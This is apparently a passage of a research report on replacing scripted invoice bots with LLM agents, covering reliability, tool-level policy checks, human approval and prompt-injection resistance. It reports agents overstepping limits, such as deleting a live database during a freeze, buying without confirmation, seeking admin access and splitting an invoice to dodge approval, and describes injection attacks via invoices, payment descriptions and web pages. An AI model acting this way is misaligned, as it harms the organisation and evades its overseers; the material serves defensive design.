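Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide some evidence from later models, though without a bot for comparison. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, did better, solving 70.2% of tasks on an average run and 61.2% on all three runs. This 9-point gap is smaller than Kimi's 15, but a company still can't tell from a single success what the agent will do on the next run.

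Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that two years of releases had improved reliability much less than accuracy. Their overall score combines how repeatable a model's results are, how well it tolerates changed conditions, and how well it predicts its own likely failures. Both papers appeared in the first half of 2026, so neither covers models released since.

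### Written rules and stated reasons

An agent can succeed at a task and still break a rule in the process. It might post a €12,000 invoice to the right account without asking the manager, which would count as a success in most of these experiments. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure compliance separately, as the share of tasks in which a second language model finds no breach of a given set of rules. They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide a rare but serious breach.

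An agent with a high compliance rate can still be less reliable than the script. If 500 invoices a month exceed €10,000 and the agent asks the manager to approve 99% of them, it posts five without approval, while the script posts none.

Rabanser and colleagues also cite cases in which agents ignored plain instructions. Besides the database deletion on Replit, they mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the required user confirmation. These cases show that agents can ignore instructions, but not how often current models break a written business policy.

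A reviewer can also read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, but this may not explain the agent's choices. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model produces this text token by token, like any other output. In Bjarnason and colleagues' example, the reasoning in both runs was sensible, and its wording affected what followed. But neither text could show why one run used the word "search" and the other "check", because the cause was a tiny numerical difference that the model could not report.

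This single case with a modest model doesn't show how often a stated reason misrepresents what led to an action. To find out, a company could change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name, and run the agent again. If the agent accepted an invoice it had rejected before but didn't mention the supplier in its reasons, the reviewer would know the reasons were incomplete.

### Writing the prompt as numbered steps

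Companies could also write the prompt more like a script. Průcha and colleagues did this after their first, looser prompts caused the agent's application to freeze. The share-price prompt had five numbered steps, the last of which told the agent to report when the price fell below 70, and the agent still failed one run in ten. For the invoices, a numbered prompt worked less well than a longer version rewritten by Claude, but even with the longer version the agent failed four runs in ten. Schulz and colleagues also gave their agent instructions in sequence and used fixed code for the downloading, yet its results changed from week to week.

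Clear instructions help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. However, the researchers could consult the scoring program as they wrote these instructions. A company can be that precise about ordinary invoices, but it has no equivalent of the scoring program to consult for a dispute over damaged goods.

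Numbered steps show the reviewer what the company wants the agent to do, and they probably make the agent more likely to do it. But the reviewer can't be as certain of what the agent will do as they could be with a bot's script, because the model may skip a step or add one.

### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An agent can write a plan for each invoice and wait for approval. A reviewer learns more from this plan than from the prompt, because the plan covers a specific case. But after approval, the plan becomes more text for the model to read, so it influences the agent's actions in the same way as the prompt.

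Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the three smaller models a fixed plan to reuse on every run at temperature zero. Compared with temperature zero alone, the share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 16.6% to 21.9% for Qwen, stayed about the same for OpenCUA, and fell from 20.5% to 16.9% for UI-TARS. In a separate test with stronger models, two rounds of refining the plans raised GPT-5 from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly from 67.3% to 66.2%. These figures measure success, so they don't show how often an agent departed from its plan.

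A plan can also become outdated as the agent works. When the agent plans its work on the €8,400 invoice, it doesn't yet know that the supplier has two open orders. Once it finds them, it will need a new plan, which the reviewer also has to read. At one minute per plan, reading the plans for 10,000 invoices a month would take 167 hours, not counting revisions.

The company could make the plan binding by having software block every action the plan doesn't include. The plan would then work as a script that a model wrote for a single invoice, and reviewing it would be much like reviewing any other generated script.

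### Reviewing records of past runs

Records show what an agent did, which its prompt and plan can't. Yagubyan suggests comparing new runs with a reference run. In the experiment, 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, so a monitor that checked only those steps would catch most of them early. Agents also succeeded more often when the order of their tools was stable, at 90.2% where similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% where it was lower.

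A monitor of this kind could easily miss the change of bank details, because the agent would first open the message and look up the supplier, as it does on a good run, and only then copy the new account into the record. To catch the change, the company would have to look for particular actions anywhere in the run.

Mehta instead treats disagreement between runs as a warning sign. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, 87 to 88% of its answers were right, 6 to 14 points better than a single run, but it left 38 to 46% of the questions unanswered. The invoice agent could work this way if each trial run stopped before posting or emailing anything and a clerk handled the cases where the runs disagreed. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

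Records of how an agent handled past invoices are a weaker guide to what it will do when a supplier sends something unusual or the provider replaces the model.

### What would restore review as a control

Review doesn't require every run to be identical. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they change properties relevant to the process. The wording of an email to the buyer may vary without harm. For the invoice agent, the relevant properties might be that it posts each valid invoice once and to the right order, doesn't change the bank details, and has the manager's approval before it posts a large amount. A reviewer who could predict these properties from the prompt would have most of what reading the script offered.

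An experiment could test this directly. Reviewers would read the agent's prompt and its list of tools, then predict these properties for a set of new invoices, including some with missing order numbers and changed bank accounts. The agent would process each invoice several times. Other reviewers would do the same with the bot's script, and the researchers would compare how often each group was right. The experiments above measure whether runs succeed or resemble one another, and an agent could do well on both measures but still act in ways the person who approved its prompt did not expect.

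If people who read the prompt predicted the agent's behavior about as well as people who read the script predicted the bot's, on both ordinary and unusual invoices, prompt review could serve the same purpose as script review. The result would apply only to the model tested.

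## Whether limits and human approval can replace a fixed path

The invoice script can reach the posting at step 11 by only one path, and for every invoice above €10,000 that path includes the manager's approval at step 9. The agent has no such fixed approval step. A reviewer who spent one second on each of its 8¹² (about 69 billion) possible sequences of twelve calls would need almost 2,200 years, and this count leaves out shorter runs and the amounts, suppliers and order numbers that a call can contain.

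Nobody can approve these sequences one by one, but the company only needs certain things to be true of all of them. If it removes the tool that corrects suppliers' records, 7¹² sequences (about 14 billion) remain, and none of them can change a bank account in those records. The company knows this without examining any of the sequences. It can try to recover the script's other guarantees in the same way, and ask people to decide whatever restrictions can't settle.

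### Limits on tools and on single actions

A list of permitted tools is the simplest and crudest limit. The agent has to post invoices, so the list must include the posting tool, which allows bad postings as well as good ones.

Limits on the arguments of a call are more precise. For any single posting, a check around the posting tool can enforce the rules in steps 8 and 9 by refusing an unapproved amount above €10,000 or an amount that differs from the order by more than 2%. The check should take its facts from the company's records, not from the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into such checks. The system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't pass a check by writing "the manager has approved this".

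Some breaches can't be detected by checking a single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice process. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. After reading a note with a hidden instruction, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. Sending it would break the user's restriction, but this can be detected only from the file's history, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

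### An €18,000 invoice in two halves

Suppose the posting tool refuses an €18,000 invoice because no manager has approved it. The agent then posts €9,000 twice. Both postings are below the approval limit, so a check on single payments lets both through.

A rule that adds up postings closes this gap. Let *S*(*s*, *i*) be the total already posted for supplier *s* and invoice *i*. The tool accepts a further posting of *x* without a manager's approval only if

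*S*(*s*, *i*) + *x* ≤ €10,000

For the first half, the sum is 0 + 9,000 = 9,000, and the tool accepts it. For the second, the sum is 9,000 + 9,000 = 18,000, and the tool blocks it until a manager approves the whole €18,000. However the agent divides the invoice, it can't post more than €10,000 of it without approval. But the first €9,000 is already in the accounts when the manager decides, so a clerk may have to reverse it if the manager says no.

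The rule can fail if the agent types the invoice number itself, because the agent can post the halves as 4711-A and 4711-B, which would then count as two invoices. The number should therefore come from the system that receives the invoices. The accounting system also has to lock the total during the check. Otherwise, if several copies of the agent work at once, two of them may read a total of zero before either has posted. Each approval also has to be limited to one use. Yu and colleagues' gate cancels a confirmation once the agent has acted on it, and even a retry after a technical failure needs a new one.

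Other rules concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for writing these rules with terms like "before" and "after". One rule lets a shop's agent open an order only after an identity check has succeeded and the identity matches the order's owner. A rule could also require the invoice agent to search for earlier postings of an invoice before posting it.

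*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. FORGE can refuse an email to an outsider if the email's history includes both untrusted text and a confidential file, but allow the same email if the confidential file isn't in its history. A similar rule would stop the agent that copies a forged bank account into a supplier's record from then posting the matching invoice. The posting tool would refuse invoices from any supplier whose account the agent has changed until a clerk has confirmed the change.

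Hossain and colleagues measured how much the history matters, using a monitor that traces each new file back to the files and records it came from. The monitor detected 69 of 80 breaches that depended on earlier events, but only 16 when they removed its memory of those events.

### Dividing duties between agents

Separation of duties requires less foresight than rules about earlier actions, which still depend on somebody foreseeing the dangerous sequence. The company can give one agent the tool for correcting suppliers' records and another the tool for posting, each with its own system account. Neither agent can then both change a supplier's bank account and post to it, in any order. The company has to enforce this separation through the system accounts' permissions, because prompts that describe different jobs would influence what the agents do but not restrict what they can do.

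This is the strongest of the four limits on what one agent can do alone, but it protects less against a mistake that both agents accept. The first might believe a forged letter and change the supplier's bank account, and the second would then post the invoice because it matches the record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Agents that run on similar models share weaknesses, and agents that exchange views can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Reid and colleagues explain how to test for these failures but don't say how common they are. For changes of bank account, a phone call to the supplier is a more independent check than a second agent.

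### Which guarantees can be rebuilt

A company can turn one of the script's guarantees into a rule if software can check whether the condition is met using records that the agent cannot alter. The table applies this test to the invoice process.

| What the script ensured | Rule around the agent's tools | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The bank account matches the record (step 5) | Refuse a posting if the accounts differ or the agent changed the record | Whether a new account is genuine |
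| No earlier posting exists (step 6) | Refuse an invoice number already posted for that supplier | Whether an invoice with a new number bills the same goods |
| The amount matches the order (step 8) | Refuse a difference above 2% | Which of two open orders the invoice belongs to |
| A manager approves large invoices (step 9) | Add up postings per supplier and invoice | Whether several small invoices are really one purchase |
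| The bot never edits suppliers' records | Remove the tool | Nothing |
| The bot never emails outsiders | Remove the tool, or allow only known addresses | Whether the content is suitable for the recipient |

Most entries in the middle column restore what the bot provided. The bot never answered the questions in the right-hand column; it either passed those cases to a clerk or posted the invoice without considering them. The company wants an agent because it might answer some of those questions, but when one comes up, a rule can only stop the agent or let it proceed.

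A supplier who splits one purchase into two €9,000 invoices to avoid needing a manager's approval can leave the same records as one who sends two honest invoices for that amount. A rule that added up all of a supplier's postings in a week would catch the split purchase, but it would also hold up every supplier who delivers twice a week. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated bank, where their rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or already paid. The agent made no payments to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, but in eight of them it diverted money to a payee from the user's history, which the rule permitted. The rule also blocked a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. An accounts department gets new suppliers' account numbers from their invoices, so it would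 probably see many such refusals.

Rules also fail when the relevant fact isn't available. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases where an action looked harmless without certain facts about the people or records involved. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. Adding the policy to the prompt helped, but inconsistently. If a company keeps its list of disputed suppliers in a spreadsheet that no tool reads, a check on the posting tool can't use the list either.

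### What enforcement does to violations and to finished work

IBM has built several kinds of policy into CUGA, its open-source agent for office work. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five points at which a policy can act:

1. An Intent Guard blocks a forbidden request before the agent starts planning.
2. A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
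3. A Tool Guide adds warnings or advice to the description of a tool.
4. A Tool Approval pauses the run before a sensitive tool call until a person confirms it.
5. An Output Formatter puts the final answer into a set form.

Only the Intent Guard and the Tool Approval can stop an action. The Playbook and the Tool Guide only influence the model, as any prompt does.

Shlomov and colleagues ran CUGA with and without policies on 27 customer-care tasks from health insurance and 26 back-office tasks. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the policies raised success from 75% to 100% on the insurance tasks and from 49.2% to 82.3% on the back-office tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, success rose from 81% to 96% and from 50.0% to 68.5%. Token use, and with it the cost, was 1.5 to 3.3 times as high with the policies as without them.

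These large gains don't show that the agent broke fewer rules, because the researchers counted finished tasks, not violations. A second experiment on the back-office tasks helps explain the gains. The agent's success rate was 46.2% without policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. According to the paper's appendix, four of the five were Playbooks and one was a Tool Guide. One policy identified questions the agent's tools couldn't answer, and another explained how to calculate an average. The experiment therefore measured the effect of better instructions and included no approval gate. The five policies also corrected errors the agent had made on the same 26 tasks, so they would probably help less on new tasks.

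Three other evaluations report both rule-breaking and task success.

| Evaluation | Model | Rule-breaking without and with enforcement | Task success without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% → 0% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
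| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | 16.3% → 0% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% → 5.0% | 86.7% → 83.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 48.3% → 5.8% | 91.7% → 88.3% |

The rows aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues measured the share of changes to bookings and orders that broke the policy. Hossain and colleagues counted attacked runs in which the agent did something forbidden, and measured task success in separate runs without an attack. Agent-C blocks every call that breaks one of its rules, so Kamath and colleagues' zeros follow from its design, and their success figures are more informative. Yu and colleagues avoided that circularity by scoring the agent with a separate set of hand-written rules.

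In these tests, enforcement only slightly reduced how much work agents finished, and sometimes increased it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests this is because a forbidden change can make a task impossible to complete, while an agent that is refused can still try something else.

But part of the gain on the airline tasks may come from inaction. When Yu and colleagues repeated that test with Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. It completed about 117 tasks, so it completed at least 89 of them without changing anything. An invoice agent can't succeed that way, because most invoices have to be posted.

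The retail test is a better guide to invoice work. The agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it (582 compared with 611), but its breaches fell from 188 to 40. The small drop in task success could be due to chance. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful conversations contained a breach, so a company that checked only whether tasks succeeded would have missed these breaches. Of the 40 remaining breaches, 21 involved two policy clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

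Badly written rules can also stop the work. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft rules from the written policy, and found that 37% of the drafts for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer had structural faults. The instruction to authenticate customers first became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers. A second program caught such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It couldn't catch a rule that worked as written but didn't match the policy, so the researchers replayed the rules over records of earlier conversations. One rule for a telecoms company would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The company with the invoice agent could likewise replay last month's 10,000 invoices before switching on a new rule.

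### When a permitted action does damage

The agent that deleted a live database on Replit had been told not to change anything during a freeze. Since the deletion went through, the freeze was evidently only an instruction and did not limit the agent's access. Removing the agent's permission to delete until the freeze ended would have prevented the loss, without anyone having to judge what the agent was trying to do.

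Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases at the company where a second model stopped its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. Lists of permitted destinations and roles would have stopped both. In the third, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Such an agent routinely stops processes, so a rule would have needed to take account of what was running. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the second model's check, and they don't show how often it fails.

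### The load on the people who approve

If the company escalates 5% of its 10,000 monthly invoices, people review 500 of them. At six minutes each, this takes 50 hours a month, about a third of a full-time job. Reviewing every invoice would take 1,000 hours.

Six minutes is enough time to open the invoice, the order and the supplier's history. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study, who had the relevant evidence on one screen, typically decided in 33 to 39 seconds. At 33 seconds each, the 500 cases would take less than five hours. A manager who clears the month's cases in an afternoon has probably not opened many documents.

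### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

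Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People rejected only six of those it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Even so, human approval is a very weak control if it stops only about one clearly dangerous command in seven. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

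In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved, on average, 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, they approved 32%, and the approved actions included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

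Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that reached them and blocked fewer out-of-task actions overall than people who had set no rules. The €10,000 limit is also an "ask" rule, so its usefulness depends entirely on how the manager responds when asked.

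Some users stop answering an agent's approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't have made an informed choice.

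The manager's situation lies somewhere between these experiments. Bad invoices are rare, as the dangerous command was for Anthropic's testers, which encourages people to approve out of habit. But the manager's job at that moment is to review, as it was for Hossain and colleagues' participants, who rejected between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests. Those participants had more reason than the manager to be suspicious, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

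### What makes reviews better

Hossain and colleagues tested how the display affects decisions. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
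| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the screen quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. When a breach ran through several intermediate steps, reviewers with either display approved 7 of 30.

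If 20 of the company's 500 escalated invoices were bad and its managers behaved like these volunteers, they would approve 11 of the bad invoices with a short description and about five with the best display. With the best display, they would also hold up 68 good invoices instead of 40. That seems worthwhile when a bad invoice costs thousands of euros, but the managers' error rates would probably differ from the volunteers' because only one invoice in 25 would be bad.

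Asking for approval less often may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and finds that safety peaks when the system escalates only some actions. Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices are bad. If the company escalates 500 invoices, including 40 of the bad ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 70% of those 40, it stops 28. If it escalates all 10,000 and a tired reviewer catches 20% of the bad ones, it stops ten. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how asking for more approvals can make a process less safe. To benefit from asking less often, the company needs a good way to choose which 500 invoices to escalate.

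One way to choose which actions need approval is by whether they can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends showing in each request whether the action can be undone, and asking for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. A clerk can reverse a posting until the company pays the invoice, but nobody can recall an email that gave one supplier another's prices. The manager's time may therefore be better spent checking emails, new bank accounts and outgoing payments than every large posting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agent platforms are making a similar move towards oversight that varies with the length and stakes of a task. It also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, so fewer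 manual approvals don't always mean less supervision.

People also seem to review larger units of work more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Many of those rejected plans may contain no error the user noticed, only an approach the user didn't prefer. Still, a manager reviewing an unusual invoice can probably judge "correct the bank account, then post €8,400" better as one plan than as two separate requests an hour apart.

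### Measurements that would settle the question

No published experiment has compared a scripted bot with an agent behind strict limits on the same business cases. A company could run one with a copy of its accounting system and four versions of the process: the script, an agent with instructions only, the same agent with rules around its tools, and that agent with both rules and human approval. The test invoices should include amounts split across several invoices, changed bank accounts, duplicates with new invoice numbers and many ordinary cases. Researchers would count the harmful actions that took effect, the valid invoices that were posted and the hours people spent. They should score the runs with rules written separately from the rules enforced during the runs. They should also report breaches visible in a single action separately from those that span several, as *ActPlane* (2026)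 does with 20 single-action rules and 18 that cover several actions.

Human approval needs its own test during live work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and having someone check the quality of a sample. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. If the company planted ten a month, it would have 120 after a year. If the managers missed a quarter of them, its estimate of their miss rate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points.

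Harmful actions that get past the rules should be much rarer, so measuring them takes more cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 difficult invoices leads to a harmful posting, the agent would have to handle about 3,000 such invoices without making a harmful posting. If it did that and resolved many of the invoices that the bot hands to clerks, the company could give up the fixed path for this process. An agent that was equally safe only because it also handed those invoices to clerks would offer little advantage over the bot.

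## Whether approving screens in advance still protects

A rule around the posting tool can block an invoice based on its supplier or amount because the tool receives them as separate values. Many older accounting systems have only screens, with no such tools. A computer-use agent can work through those screens, and *Computer use agents*, by Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu, presents this as a way to automate old systems without rewriting them. Software that monitors such an agent records clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Save" doesn't include the amount. The company then depends more on an older control, the list of applications and screens that the automation may use.

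The list of approved screens limited both what the invoice bot could act on and what could influence it. The bot also usually stopped when an approved screen changed, which was an unplanned safeguard.

### How a bot finds a field

A developer points at a field once, and the RPA software stores a selector, which describes the field by attributes such as its name, type and parent window. During a run, the bot searches the live screen for an element that matches the selector. If it finds none, the step fails, and so does the run unless the developer has scripted error handling.

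*Auto-Healing Agent*, a thread on UiPath's user forum, includes a typical error report. The bot could not find the screen element it was looking for, and the report lists the closest matches, the best of which was a 66% match. A person might have tried one of those, but the bot stopped.

Such stops are expensive. UiPath's *Technical Tuesday* reports that repairs take from a few hours to weeks, during which people do the work by hand. Rastogi and colleagues say most corporate spending on RPA goes to the engineers who repair bots. Both sources have a stake in this claim, since UiPath sells a repair product and Rastogi and colleagues work for Citi's venture-capital arm.

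### A breakdown that brings a person

Suppose an update to the accounting system replaces the field "Invoice amount" with "Amount before tax". The bot looks for the old name, fails at step 10 and reports an error. The clerk who investigates reads the new label and realises that the script now has to enter a different figure. The selector's failure has exposed a change in what the field means, although nobody designed the selector to do that.

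A computer-use agent works from a picture of the screen, not from a selector that can fail. It picks the field that seems to fit and carries on, much as the agent in the 2025 experiment found the right fields on a form that kept changing. If it types the full €8,400 into the new field and the tax rate is 20%, the posting is €1,400 too high. At 10,000 invoices a month, it could repeat that mistake more than 300 times a day. A capable agent may well read the label and enter €7,000, which the bot could not do. Even then, the company learns that the form has changed only if the agent reports it.

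The bot's stop is a crude control, though, because it depends on whether the update changed an attribute in the selector, which has little to do with whether the change matters. The bot stops when a button is renamed, even if the button does the same thing as before. But if a field keeps its technical name and is now meant for a different figure, the bot keeps entering the old one.

A company that switches to an agent can replace this accident with a deliberate check. Before each posting, ordinary software could compare the labels on the form with an approved set and hold the invoice if they differ. The check would catch a changed label such as "Amount before tax", and a moved button would no longer halt the work. The software needs the labels as text, which an old terminal system may not supply in a usable form.

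### Bots that repair themselves

UiPath sells something in between, called Healing Agent. The bot keeps its script, and Healing Agent steps in when the bot can't find an element. According to UiPath's *Use cases for Healing Agent*, it detects that a selector has changed, generates a new one, validates it and runs the step again. UiPath's *Recovery strategies* adds that several methods, some based on AI and some deterministic, propose matches, which Healing Agent compares before choosing an element. The *Healing Agent release notes* (2025) announce a method that searches by a plain-language description, which for step 11 might be "the button that saves the posting".

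According to UiPath, Healing Agent can recommend a fix after a failure or apply one during the run. If it only recommends a fix, the bot still stops and the person who responds has a suggestion to work from, whereas a fix applied during the run lets the bot continue without stopping. Developers can choose for each step, and UiPath's *Healing Agent user guide* lists "Disabled" and "Recommendation only" among the settings. The company could allow repairs during the run at step 2, which takes the next invoice from a folder, and only recommendations at steps 10 and 11, which fill in and save the posting.

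Since May 2025, UiPath's AI Trust Layer policy has also let administrators centrally turn off the recovery methods that use generative AI. Healing Agent still makes repairs when these methods are off, but it falls back on matching text by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

The fallback is deterministic, but it doesn't account for what a button does. In the earlier example, an update replaces "Save" with "Save as draft" and "Save and pay". "Save" differs from the first by nine characters and from the second by eight, so on that measure alone the payment button is the better match. Healing Agent also uses other attributes and validates its choice, so it might not click that button. But a company that wants the bot to stop at a changed "Save" button has to disable healing for that step, not just switch off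 the AI.

UiPath says Healing Agent can also close a window that covers the form. The window will usually be a harmless notice about new features, but it might be a warning that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday. Without healing, the bot would probably have stopped at that warning.

### When text on the screen acts as an instruction

A self-repairing bot still follows its script, so a sentence in an invoice can't give it a new task. An agent lacks that protection, because the model may act on any sentence in its input.

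Suppose an invoice contains a sentence asking the company to change the supplier's bank account. The bot never reads the sentence, and a careful clerk would check the request before acting on it. The agent may change the account and then post the invoice. It has used only approved screens, so a check against the approved list would find nothing wrong. *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a user's post on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, describes the same case and notes that the accountant may never see the sentence.

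In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested this weakness on a real product. Their firm, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks. In the test, an attacker sends €0.02 to a customer of the online bank Bunq and writes an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asks the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and can deliver a personalised phishing message. The app and the transaction record both belonged to the bank, but the description came from outside, and a company that approves an application can't vouch for everything that strangers write into it.

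Reviewers who approve applications one at a time also overlook what an agent can carry between them. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text on one page could lead the agent to read data from another site. Six approved applications give 30 possible routes from one to another, which the reviewer has probably not considered.

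Attackers are already trying such methods outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

### How often the attacks succeed

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

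Later models resist attacks much better. In July, Anthropic published results for four of its models in the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 5. In the computer-use test, an attack program from the security firm Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In the browser test, the attacker had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

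| Model | Computer use, no added safeguards | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |

Probes check tool output for text that looks like an injected instruction and flag it before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

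The 0.54% average success rate for attacks on Opus 5 amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts. The average would greatly understate the risk to a company whose invoice process resembled that scenario.

The "may" in The Decoder's headline about the browser result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is justified. The zero applies only with auto mode on, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the attacker might still break up to 2.3% of similar ones. Anthropic also explains in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it first generated its browser attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, so someone who worked on the current model might do better. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that OpenAI and Britain's National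 Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection.

The September card also includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. When Fable 5.1 ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% on graphical screens. The overall success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan reached those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

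Rates on the same benchmark can go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and a safety filter had begun passing some requests to an older model. On coding tasks, a better-trained attack program raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, and probes reduced it only to 18.21%. Coding differs from invoice work, and the attack program had trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, which few real attackers could do. Even so, a low rate may result as much from weak attacks as from the model's resistance.

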